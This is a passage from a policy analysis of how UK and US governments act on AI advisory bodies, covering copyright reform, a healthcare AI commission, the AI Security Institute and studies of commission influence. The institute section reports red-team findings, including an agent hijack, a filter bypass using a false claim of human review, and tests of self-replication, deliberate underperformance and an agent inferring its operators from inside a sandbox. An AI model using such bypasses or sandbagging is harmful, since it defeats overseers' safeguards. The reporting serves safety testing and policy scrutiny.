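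Ministers did little about Hall and Pesenti's recommendation on data mining for more than four years. In June 2022 they announced a copyright exception that went much further than the recommendation. It would have allowed mining of any kind of work for any purpose, with no right for owners to opt out. Musicians and publishers protested. A House of Lords committee called the proposal "misguided" in January 2023, and within weeks a minister told MPs that the government would not go ahead. Officials then tried to get AI companies and copyright owners to agree on a voluntary code, but the talks had collapsed by February 2024.

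In December 2024 the new government consulted on another version, which would let owners opt out. Clifford's plan came out a month later, and its recommendation 24 was to make the British rules at least as competitive as the European Union's. The government replied only that it had launched a consultation, with a delivery date of the end of 2024. That deadline had passed before the reply was published, so an official counting commitments could have marked the recommendation as met immediately.

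Peers then used a data bill to press for more protection for copyright owners. To get the bill through, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, offered a working group of parliamentarians, a progress statement after six months, and a report with an economic assessment within nine months of the bill becoming law (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025)). When an MP asked whether the government planned new AI legislation covering copyright, the minister Kanishka Narayan answered in January 2026 by listing the laws that already applied, including the copyright framework (Parallel Parliament). The government published the promised report that March and said it no longer had a preferred option.

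In nearly nine years, ministers accepted the recommendation once, in a stronger form than Hall and Pesenti had proposed, then withdrew their acceptance within eight months, and the law did not change. Many writers and musicians would call this a success, and a low implementation rate does not prove that a government has chosen badly. But Hall and Pesenti had asked about published research, and the dispute that stopped the reform was mostly about songs, books and pictures. A narrow exception for journals might have passed fairly quietly in 2018, before generative AI made the subject highly contentious.

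### Forty-four recommendations accepted in 26 days

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in Britain, set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its members included people from Google and Microsoft, according to HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025), and Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, chaired it. In the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the agency's chief executive promised that the MHRA "will act on the recommendations", which the commission would not make for another year.

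The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after a call for evidence, public events and meetings with doctors and industry (MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026)). The commissioners mainly argued that approving an AI device once is not enough, because its software may change after doctors start using it. They wanted rules that cover a device's whole life and are stricter where the risk is greater. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)).

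The government accepted every recommendation, but very little has happened yet, as expected after only two months. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the first steps and their dates. The last column below suggests what an outside checker should look for.

| First step | Date | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|
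| Open the third phase of AI Airlock, where companies test AI devices under the regulator's supervision | 6 October 2026 | Companies complete the tests, and the agency changes its rules because of them |
| Draft guidance on updating AI devices already in use | By December 2026 | Final guidance that manufacturers follow |
| Consult on which AI products are medical devices, and in which risk class | 2027 | New rules in force |
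| Publish a timetable for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 | Dates and named bodies that outsiders can check |
| Explore approval in stages, with early use under close supervision | To be set | NHS patients treated with a device approved this way |

Only the call for Airlock applications can confidently be counted as complete. The agency was already running a second phase, so it might well have begun a third without the commission. The government also accepted a recommendation for tougher enforcement powers, which would count as delivered when the agency can use them. It will take several more years, and a baseline measured now, to find out whether any of this made patients safer or got useful devices to them sooner.

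In late 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert panel that advises on new technology, made 15 recommendations on AI as a medical device. The UK government accepted them in March 2025 in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025), according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). But some of the acceptances changed nothing. The council wanted manufacturers to prove that they had dealt with bias and with devices that work badly on new groups of patients, and the government answered that existing regulations would cover these risks. Six months after the government's reply, the MHRA launched a new commission on much the same question.

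### The human rights committee's 20 recommendations

Four days after the healthcare commission reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published very different proposals. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025 and heard evidence in ten sessions from academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee concluded that the law was "patchy and confused". It also found that companies that build AI systems could too easily pass legal responsibility to the firms and public bodies that use them, which often have no means of finding faults in the systems.

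Rijo (2026) counted 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions from the committee in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee asked for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator with the power to punish. Everyone in the supply chain, including developers, would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for those with more influence over the system. High-risk systems would need approval before use. Some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, would be illegal, as would very powerful systems that might cause widespread harm and escape human control.

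Its members could argue that the government had already promised part of this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers committed to seeking legislation on the most powerful AI models, and in the reply to Clifford they repeated that they would consult on it. No AI bill had followed by 16 July 2026, when a minister told the Lords about a "regulation for growth Bill" instead (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation*).

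The government had until 14 November, two months after the report, to answer the committee, and it missed the deadline. It still had not replied on 1 December, when ten organisations, including Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had written a letter about AI on 30 November, but he sent it to a different committee, the Liaison Committee (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

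The reply was late, but that does not mean the recommendations were refused. The department responsible for AI had been reorganised in July, and the committee was encouraged that the minister, Narayan, had kept the subject and gained a seat at Cabinet. Still, the healthcare commission had 44 recommendations accepted in a third of the time.

### Whether ministers' own advisers ask for less

One explanation is that bodies set up by ministers make smaller requests, which governments accept more readily, as Meg Russell found with Commons committees.

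| Body | Set up by | Recommendations | Time to reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Pesenti, 2017 | Ministers | 18 | 6 months | Sector Deal, no itemised verdicts |
| Lords AI committee, 2018 | Parliament | 74, with conclusions | 2 months | Much of it pointed to existing plans |
| Regulatory Horizons Council, 2022 | Ministers | 15 | Over 2 years | Accepted |
| Clifford, 2025 | Ministers | 50 | Same day | 47 accepted, 2 in part |
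| Healthcare commission, 2026 | MHRA | 44 | 26 days | All accepted |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Parliament | 20 | None after 78 days | None |

The two reports of September 2026 fit the explanation well. Many of the healthcare commission's recommendations are uncontroversial, such as better educational material and earlier conversations between companies and regulators, both listed in HTN's summary. The human rights committee wanted a new regulator, new crimes or penalties, and a ban on some kinds of AI.

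In the earlier cases, asking for less did not reliably get a better response. The Lords asked for little regulation in 2018, and their 2020 follow-up did not favour a separate AI law either, according to CMS's *AI in the UK*. Even so, one law firm called the reply non-committal. Clifford asked for a twentyfold increase in public computing and a ten-year investment commitment, and ministers agreed the same day. The healthcare commission also made harder requests, including the stronger enforcement powers listed in the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

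Clifford and the healthcare commissioners both asked for things their sponsors wanted. Ministers had promised growth and were looking for ways to get it. The MHRA set up a commission that recommended giving the MHRA more power, and then published the government's acceptance. This doesn't make the advice bad, and the agency may well need the powers. But a sponsor that chooses the question and the people who answer it will usually get recommendations it can accept, however much they ask for.

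Who would pay also matters. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of Clifford's plan, while the human rights committee's proposals would put new burdens on companies that ministers were courting. In October 2026, while the committee was still waiting for a reply, the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide a new government laboratory with up to £200 million in free use of their models. There is no evidence that this delayed the reply, but it shows how closely ministers were working with the developers that the committee wanted to regulate.

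Ministers were no more willing to accept contentious recommendations when they came from their own adviser. Only three of Clifford's 50 recommendations did not get a plain "Agree", and two of those concerned copyright and one immigration. Copyright is also the closest these cases come to a direct dispute between the two kinds of body. Reviews commissioned by ministers asked for looser rules on text and data mining in 2017 and 2025, while a parliamentary committee argued against loosening them in 2023 and has so far prevailed.

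## Observation: what AI safety institutes have done since 2023

AI safety institutes publish few recommendations, so nobody can calculate an implementation rate for them. Unlike a commission, which hears witnesses, writes a report and closes, an institute stays open and employs its own scientists to test new AI models. Its advice consists mostly of test results, such as how far a model got in a simulated cyberattack or how easily testers broke the model's safeguards, and ministers and companies decide what to do about them. The best evidence of an institute's influence is therefore that someone acted differently after receiving a result.

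The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for creating the British institute: companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and some tests needed secret knowledge that only governments had. For example, checking whether a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent would work requires knowing how to make one, and governments rarely share that knowledge with software companies.

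### Britain's institute under four names

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Within months the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In their second progress report, its staff described it as "a start-up inside government". By then they had 11 partner organisations and had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI. That November ministers turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute. In a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament, a committee chair complained to a witness about the "continual name changes", before the government renamed the institute once more.

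Running tests costs far more than hiring a single reviewer such as Lighthill. The AI Security Institute had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report*. It later passed 100 technical staff and told recruits it had a budget of £66 million a year. It has also put more than £15 million into grants for outside research. Leung, now its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute much more direct access to Downing Street than most commissions have after they report.

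The UK institute took its fourth name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. The government said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

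Research on the danger of losing control of AI continued, however. Kyle, then Technology Secretary, wrote in a letter explaining the change that the government still had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Later that year, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* included test results on risks from the models themselves. The success rate on tests of self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself onto other computers, had risen from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Some models could also deliberately do badly on a test when told to, though the testers had no evidence of models doing either thing unprompted.

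A reassuring test result is less reliable if the model can hide what it is able to do. The AI Security Institute gave testers another reason for caution in April 2026, when it described putting an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed environment on its own research platform. OpenClaw still worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

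### Access by consent

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release. But in 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the science committee were worried by press reports that the institute had been unable to get some models in time.

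Cooperation improved after that. British and American testers examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. The British government signed memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent and not contracts, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and with Google DeepMind at the end of that year. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. That total probably overstates the institute's access to unreleased systems, because the models in its first published exercise were already public.

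Testers examine whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, whether its safeguards are weak, and whether it can act without supervision. The institute has released Inspect, its software for running these tests, so other researchers can check some of its methods. They cannot check everything, because publishing a detailed account of how to make a model explain a pathogen would be dangerous.

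### Flaws that companies fixed

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before many people use them. He gave no examples, but two companies have.

In September 2025 OpenAI described what government testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer by itself. The American institute found two security flaws. By combining them with a trick that hijacked the agent, an attacker could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in the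 same product and in GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its monitoring system and retrained some of its filters.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Testers from both institutes had attacked the filters that screen conversations with its Claude models for information about weapons. They found that a false claim that a human had reviewed the text could get harmful material past a filter, and Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack disguised a whole harmful exchange so that the filters missed it, and the company redesigned its safeguards to address such attacks.

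The accounts are good evidence because they describe particular flaws and repairs. But they come from two companies that benefit from appearing careful, and whose own testers might have found the same problems later. The repairs also did not make the systems secure. In its trends report, the British institute said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 got much more attention but is weaker evidence of influence. Anthropic kept the model from general release because it could find and exploit serious software flaws. The institute tested it and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. According to The Spectator Australia, the institute confirmed that Mythos was substantially more capable at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. The magazine's contributor called the British government's response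 "tepid". The institute's finding supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, which the company had already made for its own reasons.

In every documented case, an institute told a company about a flaw that the company was glad to fix. There seems to be no public case of a company cancelling or delaying a release because an institute advised it to.

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up this limit in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. Byrne (2026), the committee's Labour chair, had complained to the institute's director on 7 September that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date finally offered fell when MPs would be away.

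The institute appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, when the committee opened its inquiry. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, explaining why safety concerns had made them leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to them and described their work with the institute. Institute staff spoke last, alongside officials. The committee agreed its report four weeks later, which is very fast for a parliamentary inquiry, and presented it as the first of a series.

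The MPs praised the institute and wanted to protect its staff and working relationships. But they pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They listed ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of a statutory right to examine models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. They concluded that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable, and recommended measures including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

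In January 2026 an MP asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute judged would seriously help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan, a minister, answered that AI should be regulated at the point of use and pointed to sector-specific laws. Those laws can punish people who misuse a model, but they are much less helpful before release, and nobody can recall the copies once a company publishes a model's weights.

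Several politicians raised the issue that autumn. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Byrne only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

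The government had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which is different from giving it statutory powers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* explains that the aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. Such a law would make it harder for a later minister to close the institute, as ministers closed the AI Council in 2023, but it would not oblige any company to hand over a model. When the Technology Secretary was asked in July 2025 whether he would give the institute statutory powers, a junior minister, Feryal Clark, answered for him. Her reply, as published by Parallel Parliament, did not mention the institute.

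### A letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, and in particular whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

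The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Commons Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other select committees. Byrne, a member, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), which gives the prime minister's four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps based inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. And governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would do harm. Burnham also sent the committee a two-page letter on AI, which his office published that evening.

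Some of the directors' caution disappeared as other people repeated their advice. Reuters reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the letter described recursive self-improvement as having "come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words, spoken between the two passages he was quoting. The phrase "dangerous tipping point" in the day's headlines was also his. Burnham did read out the directors' statements of uncertainty.

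According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and offered other countries the institute's help in testing models. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of that money will go to the institute.

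The institute's four-page letter cannot explain all of this, because Burnham was already acting before it arrived. He had told the United Nations in September that Britain would work towards standards for the most capable systems. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, a day before the letter arrived, and the Cabinet committee would have taken longer than a day to design. The letter was probably a formal version of advice he had already heard, written so that he could quote it. Burnham told MPs that his intervention came from the institute, from conversations with the companies and from other leaders. He had also heard that more AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

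Part of this fits Weiss's idea of findings used as ammunition. But the institute had probably helped to form the position it was now supporting, which commissions seldom get the chance to do. This is the clearest case so far of an institute's advice changing what a government says. Any effect on companies' behaviour depends on measures that are not yet law. The table compares the ten gaps with the prime minister's proposals.

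| Gap identified by the committee | Prime minister's proposal, 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | None |
| Statutory access to models | Voluntary evaluation by the institute |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts to check developers |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | General principle that people can detect faults and step in |
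| Safety evidence before release | None |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Developers to report quickly, with no legal duty announced |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | General principle of stepping in, with no power announced |
| Safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Keep models out of the hands of bad actors |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

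Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report, and they do on verification and reporting. He then asked whether the companies would cooperate, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about it. Burnham replied that some people in the companies were worried by the speed of development and had told him that governments needed to intervene. By convention, the government should respond to the committee's report by mid-January 2027.

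### The American centre

The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, after the executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to serve as the industry's main contact in government, agree on voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that might burden American companies.

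The centre continued testing models, although Lutnick had presented the change as a break with the past. Its staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a few weeks after the centre's name lost the word "safety". The larger change was in the assessment of foreign systems. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones and were easier to hijack. The tests may well have been sound, but the centre's duty to promote American industry makes it a less than ideal judge of that industry's competitors.

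Congress has begun to give the centre a legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would write the centre into law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's advertised budget.

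Obernolte thought even $20 million was too little. He proposed $100 million and removing a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman promised to settle the amount later. Obernolte was also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a wider draft that would combine the centre's legal status with safety rules for the most advanced models and a ban on many state AI laws. The bill on its own had almost no opponents in committee, but it would have many if it were tied to a ban on state laws.

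The American centre may have been renamed again. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* listed among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably the same centre. Institutes have no closing date, but without a statute their names, remits and survival depend on whoever is in office.

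### The network and the International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members run joint tests, partly to find out whether two teams measuring the same model get the same answer. Britain coordinates the network, which cannot bind its members or any company. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

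The British institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, but a large group of experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it. They assess published research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it brings and how well technical safeguards work. An interim version with input from 30 countries appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The experts run no tests of their own and make no policy recommendations, a restriction the General Assembly also placed on the UN's scientific panel.

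This restriction makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part, because none of them has to accept a proposal. It also means that the four steps from recommendation to effect cannot start. The report can still affect how officials think. Kyle cited it in his letter about the institute's new name, when he argued that the danger might come from AI models as well as from criminals who use them. He used it to explain a decision, but the letter doesn't show that it led to the decision. The visible evidence of the report's influence is mostly citations like this one, which are hard to interpret even though they are easy to count.

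### Whether the institute should have powers

The institute itself has not asked to become a regulator. In its October paper, it said that it did not seek to impose requirements on developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards. Presumably it wants companies to keep sharing information voluntarily. A company that shows an unfinished model to a friendly expert may get useful criticism. If that expert could fine it or block the release, its lawyers would decide what to disclose, probably the legal minimum. Companies have given the institutes access to filters and internal information that an ordinary regulator might have spent years in court to obtain.

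Deciding what a statute should require is also difficult. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that experts still disagree about which risks are real, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A law that fixed particular tests in 2024 would have been out of date within a year. Britain's reach is also limited because, as the Commons committee acknowledged, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. If ministers forbade a release, they would keep the model from British customers but do little to stop a hostile hacker abroad.

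The case for powers rests on the situations where voluntary cooperation is least useful. A company has good reason to accept help fixing a bug, but much less reason to accept advice that would delay it by months while a competitor releases its own model. That is when the public most needs the company to follow the advice. Voluntary access also lets the company choose what the testers see and when. The institute noted in its own paper that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a system, so a test just before release may come too late.

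The campaign group ControlAI calls for a new regulator in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, arguing that British law has no binding rules adequate to risks that some company heads themselves describe as a threat of extinction. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Existing regulators could not easily do the job because many lack the money, powers and technical expertise, as the Tony Blair Institute points out in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The people with the expertise mostly work at the government's AI safety institute, so a new regulator would have to hire them away or depend on them.

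Parliament could give the institute a legal right of access without giving it enforcement powers. Britain's air accident investigators can demand wreckage and records by law, but they do not license airlines or punish them. The institute could have a similar right to examine models and receive incident reports, while a minister or regulator made any decision to stop a release. Companies would still be warier than they are now, since the institute's findings could be used as evidence against them. On the present record, though, the loss of cooperation would probably be smaller than the gain in access, because every documented success of voluntary testing involved something the company wanted to fix anyway.

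The EU may soon provide better evidence on whether the British institute should have legal powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse, while the same companies cooperate with the British institute voluntarily. If they keep telling the institute things that they withhold from the Commission, the institute's directors will have a strong argument for leaving it without such powers.

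## Statistical studies: which commissions get their recommendations adopted

AI advisory bodies are too few, and spread across too many countries, to compare statistically. The best figures are for bodies that advised on other subjects, mainly American commissions on national security and committees of the British House of Commons. Researchers can compare dozens of these bodies to see what the influential ones had in common, which they cannot learn from a single history such as Alvey's.

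In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama credits Thomas Wolanin with the first systematic study, which in 1975 traced the American government's response to 99 commissions. Wolanin found that Congress or the executive branch had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. This is a generous test, since a commission would pass it with one important proposal adopted and 19 ignored. The finding also doesn't explain why the other half failed, which is the question Tama took up.

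### Tama's 51 commissions

Tama identified 51 American commissions on national security that reported between 1981 and 2006. To qualify, a commission had to be a temporary panel of at least two people, including a private citizen, that Congress or the executive branch created to give advice and report within four years. Lighthill would not have qualified, because he worked alone. The definition also excludes panels of the Defense Science Board, such as the one that endorsed Strategic Computing, and the base-closing commissions, whose lists the president and Congress must accept or reject as a whole.

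Tama expected three conditions to make a commission more influential. The most important was a crisis, which he defined as a disaster or a government scandal. Either one makes existing arrangements unpopular and puts pressure on politicians to find a proposal to support, which a commission can supply. He also expected commissions set up by the president or an agency to have more influence than those set up by Congress. Congress takes longer to appoint members and tends to produce panels more divided by party, so the pressure may have passed by the time they report. He thought a narrow mandate helped too, because members can more easily agree on a small subject and then campaign for their proposals.

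If Tama is right, a president who appoints a commission solely to escape blame after a scandal will usually get more reform than one who appoints a commission to advance a policy. President George W. Bush appointed both kinds. His commission on privatising Social Security won no Democratic support, Tama recalls in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. The commission Bush set up in 2004 to relieve pressure over the missing Iraqi weapons led to a reorganisation of the FBI.

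Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tested these expectations with two measures of impact that he designed. He controlled for other characteristics so that he would not mistake the effect of, say, a commission's narrow mandate for the effect of a crisis. According to Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, he counted a commission as successful if it stimulated new laws or policies, even if these did no lasting good.

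FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) summarises Tama's averages. Commissions that the executive created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, while commissions without a crisis had around 31 per cent fully adopted. FDD's wording does not make it entirely clear whether both figures count adoption the same way.

The difference of about 19 percentage points is large, but 51 commissions make a small sample. If adoption rates typically vary by 30 points from one commission to the next, and about half of the commissions followed a crisis, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 8 points. Luck alone would often produce a difference of 8 points but rarely one of 19, though the true difference could easily be 10 or 30.

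### Expertise and credibility

Tama also tested whether commissions have more influence when their members know more about the subject, but the evidence favoured the conditions he had proposed himself. He concluded that most commissions owe their influence to political credibility, which comes from independence, prestige and having members from both parties. A unanimous report from such a panel is a sign to politicians that its proposals are sound and acceptable to the other side.

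Most governments have filled their AI bodies with scientists and executives, but on Tama's account, a former senator from each party would do more to get an AI report's recommendations adopted than two more professors. In The Wilson Quarterly, he used the 2010 commission on the federal debt as an example of a panel without this advantage. Twelve of its 18 members were serving in Congress and faced the same party pressures as their colleagues, and only 11 members approved its proposals.

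Tama's explanation depends partly on how the public sees commissions, and the evidence on that is less favourable. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) reports four survey experiments on how people react to different kinds of presidential action. The results challenge the idea that people find commissions more credible or effective, though a president could use one to look active without losing support. This weakens Tama's explanation but does not refute it, because politicians may still trust a unanimous report when voters do not.

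### Crises that would have forced change anyway

Governments often act after a disaster whether or not they appoint a commission, so comparing adoption rates will exaggerate the influence of crisis commissions. For example, a government might have carried out 20 per cent of a commission's recommendations without being asked in the year after a disaster, but only 5 per cent in a quiet year. Subtracting these shares from adoption rates of 50 per cent for the crisis commission and 31 per cent for the other leaves contributions of 30 and 26 points, which reduces the gap between them from 19 points to 4.

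Tama could not settle this question with statistics, so he turned to eight case studies and interviews with 209 commissioners, staff and officials. His introductory example is the 2004 weapons commission, chaired by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, which made 74 proposals. Two of them were to combine the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work in one service and to create a national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the new service and Justice officials disagreed about the new division, but President Bush imposed both within about a year.

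A Justice Department official told Tama, "They wouldn't have happened but for the commission." A senior FBI official agreed and acknowledged that the bureau had resisted. The FBI official's statement is better evidence than the congressional aide's similar claim about the Department of Homeland Security, because people rarely exaggerate the influence of a body that defeated them. Another official said the White House had not been considering such large changes before the commission reported.

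The attacks of September 11 allow a rough comparison between two bodies that studied the same crisis. The joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees uncovered serious failures but split along party lines and attracted little public support for its proposals. The 9/11 Commission, made up of five Democrats and five Republicans who held no elected office, then issued a unanimous report in July 2004. The crisis alone had not led Congress to overhaul the intelligence agencies in the nearly three years before that report, but Congress did so later that year, against the initial opposition of Bush and powerful committee leaders.

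The 9/11 Commission is also an exception to Tama's second condition, since Congress created it and it took about a year and a half. Speed evidently matters less when the public is still angry.

Governments also choose which crises to give to a commission. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a statistical study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, found that governments use expert commissions to manage blame after critical events, but hold back when giving authority to experts seems too risky. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Tama thought a commission had a good chance of making a difference, but Senate Republicans blocked the bill to create one. The commissions politicians feared most may therefore be missing from the data, which would make commissions look more successful than they would if those had been created too.

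### Who decides what counts as adopted

Amy Zegart reviewed 12 bodies that examined American intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks, and found that governments had followed little of their advice. Her finding is compatible with Tama's, because most of the bodies were not formed in response to a crisis, and Tama expects such bodies to fail.

The two scholars also set different standards. Tama counts the commission on the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa as a success because it led to more money for embassy security. Erik Dahl pointed out in his review of the book that the commission did not change how Americans saw terrorism or prevent the attacks of 2001. Both judgements are reasonable, but only Tama's can be recorded in a table of adopted recommendations.

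The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the sister body of the National Security Commission on AI, shows how much a commission's measured success depends on the scoring rule. By Tama's conditions, it should have done poorly, because Congress created it, no particular disaster led to it and its mandate was broad. FDD presents it as an exception. Within two years of its March 2020 report, Congress and the executive had implemented 58 per cent of its 82 recommendations.

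That figure includes partly implemented recommendations. Edwards (2024), in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*, found that 25 of the 82 recommendations, or 30.5 per cent, had been fully implemented. Tama also counts only full adoption, and his average for commissions without a crisis was around 31 per cent. By that measure, the supposed exception did about as well as he would have predicted.

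FDD adds that three-quarters of the recommendations had been implemented after five years. FDD houses the commission's successor, which makes the annual assessments. Any commission will also score better the longer people track its recommendations. Laura Bate, a senior director at the commission, told MeriTalk that its staff used public statements, as well as laws, budgets and executive orders, to judge progress. Public statements are better evidence that officials have accepted a recommendation than that they have carried it out.

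Adoption rates also don't measure whether the advice was good. CSIS's critical review, *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity*, argued that officials should ignore the commission's recommendations aimed at imaginary catastrophes, or give them low priority. Doing so would have lowered the commission's adoption rate but, by the review's account, improved policy.

### Commons committees and the fear of scrutiny

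House of Commons select committees probably made about 19,000 recommendations to central government between 1997 and 2010, or 1,450 a year, according to the Nuffield Foundation. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tracked what happened to the recommendations of seven committees over that period and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government.

The government implemented about a third of the recommendations that called for significant change. This is probably the most useful figure in the study, because it excludes the many small requests that raise a committee's overall rate. It is close to Tama's 31 per cent for commissions without a crisis. The two studies used different rules in different countries, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both suggest that governments usually do not adopt substantial recommendations in ordinary times.

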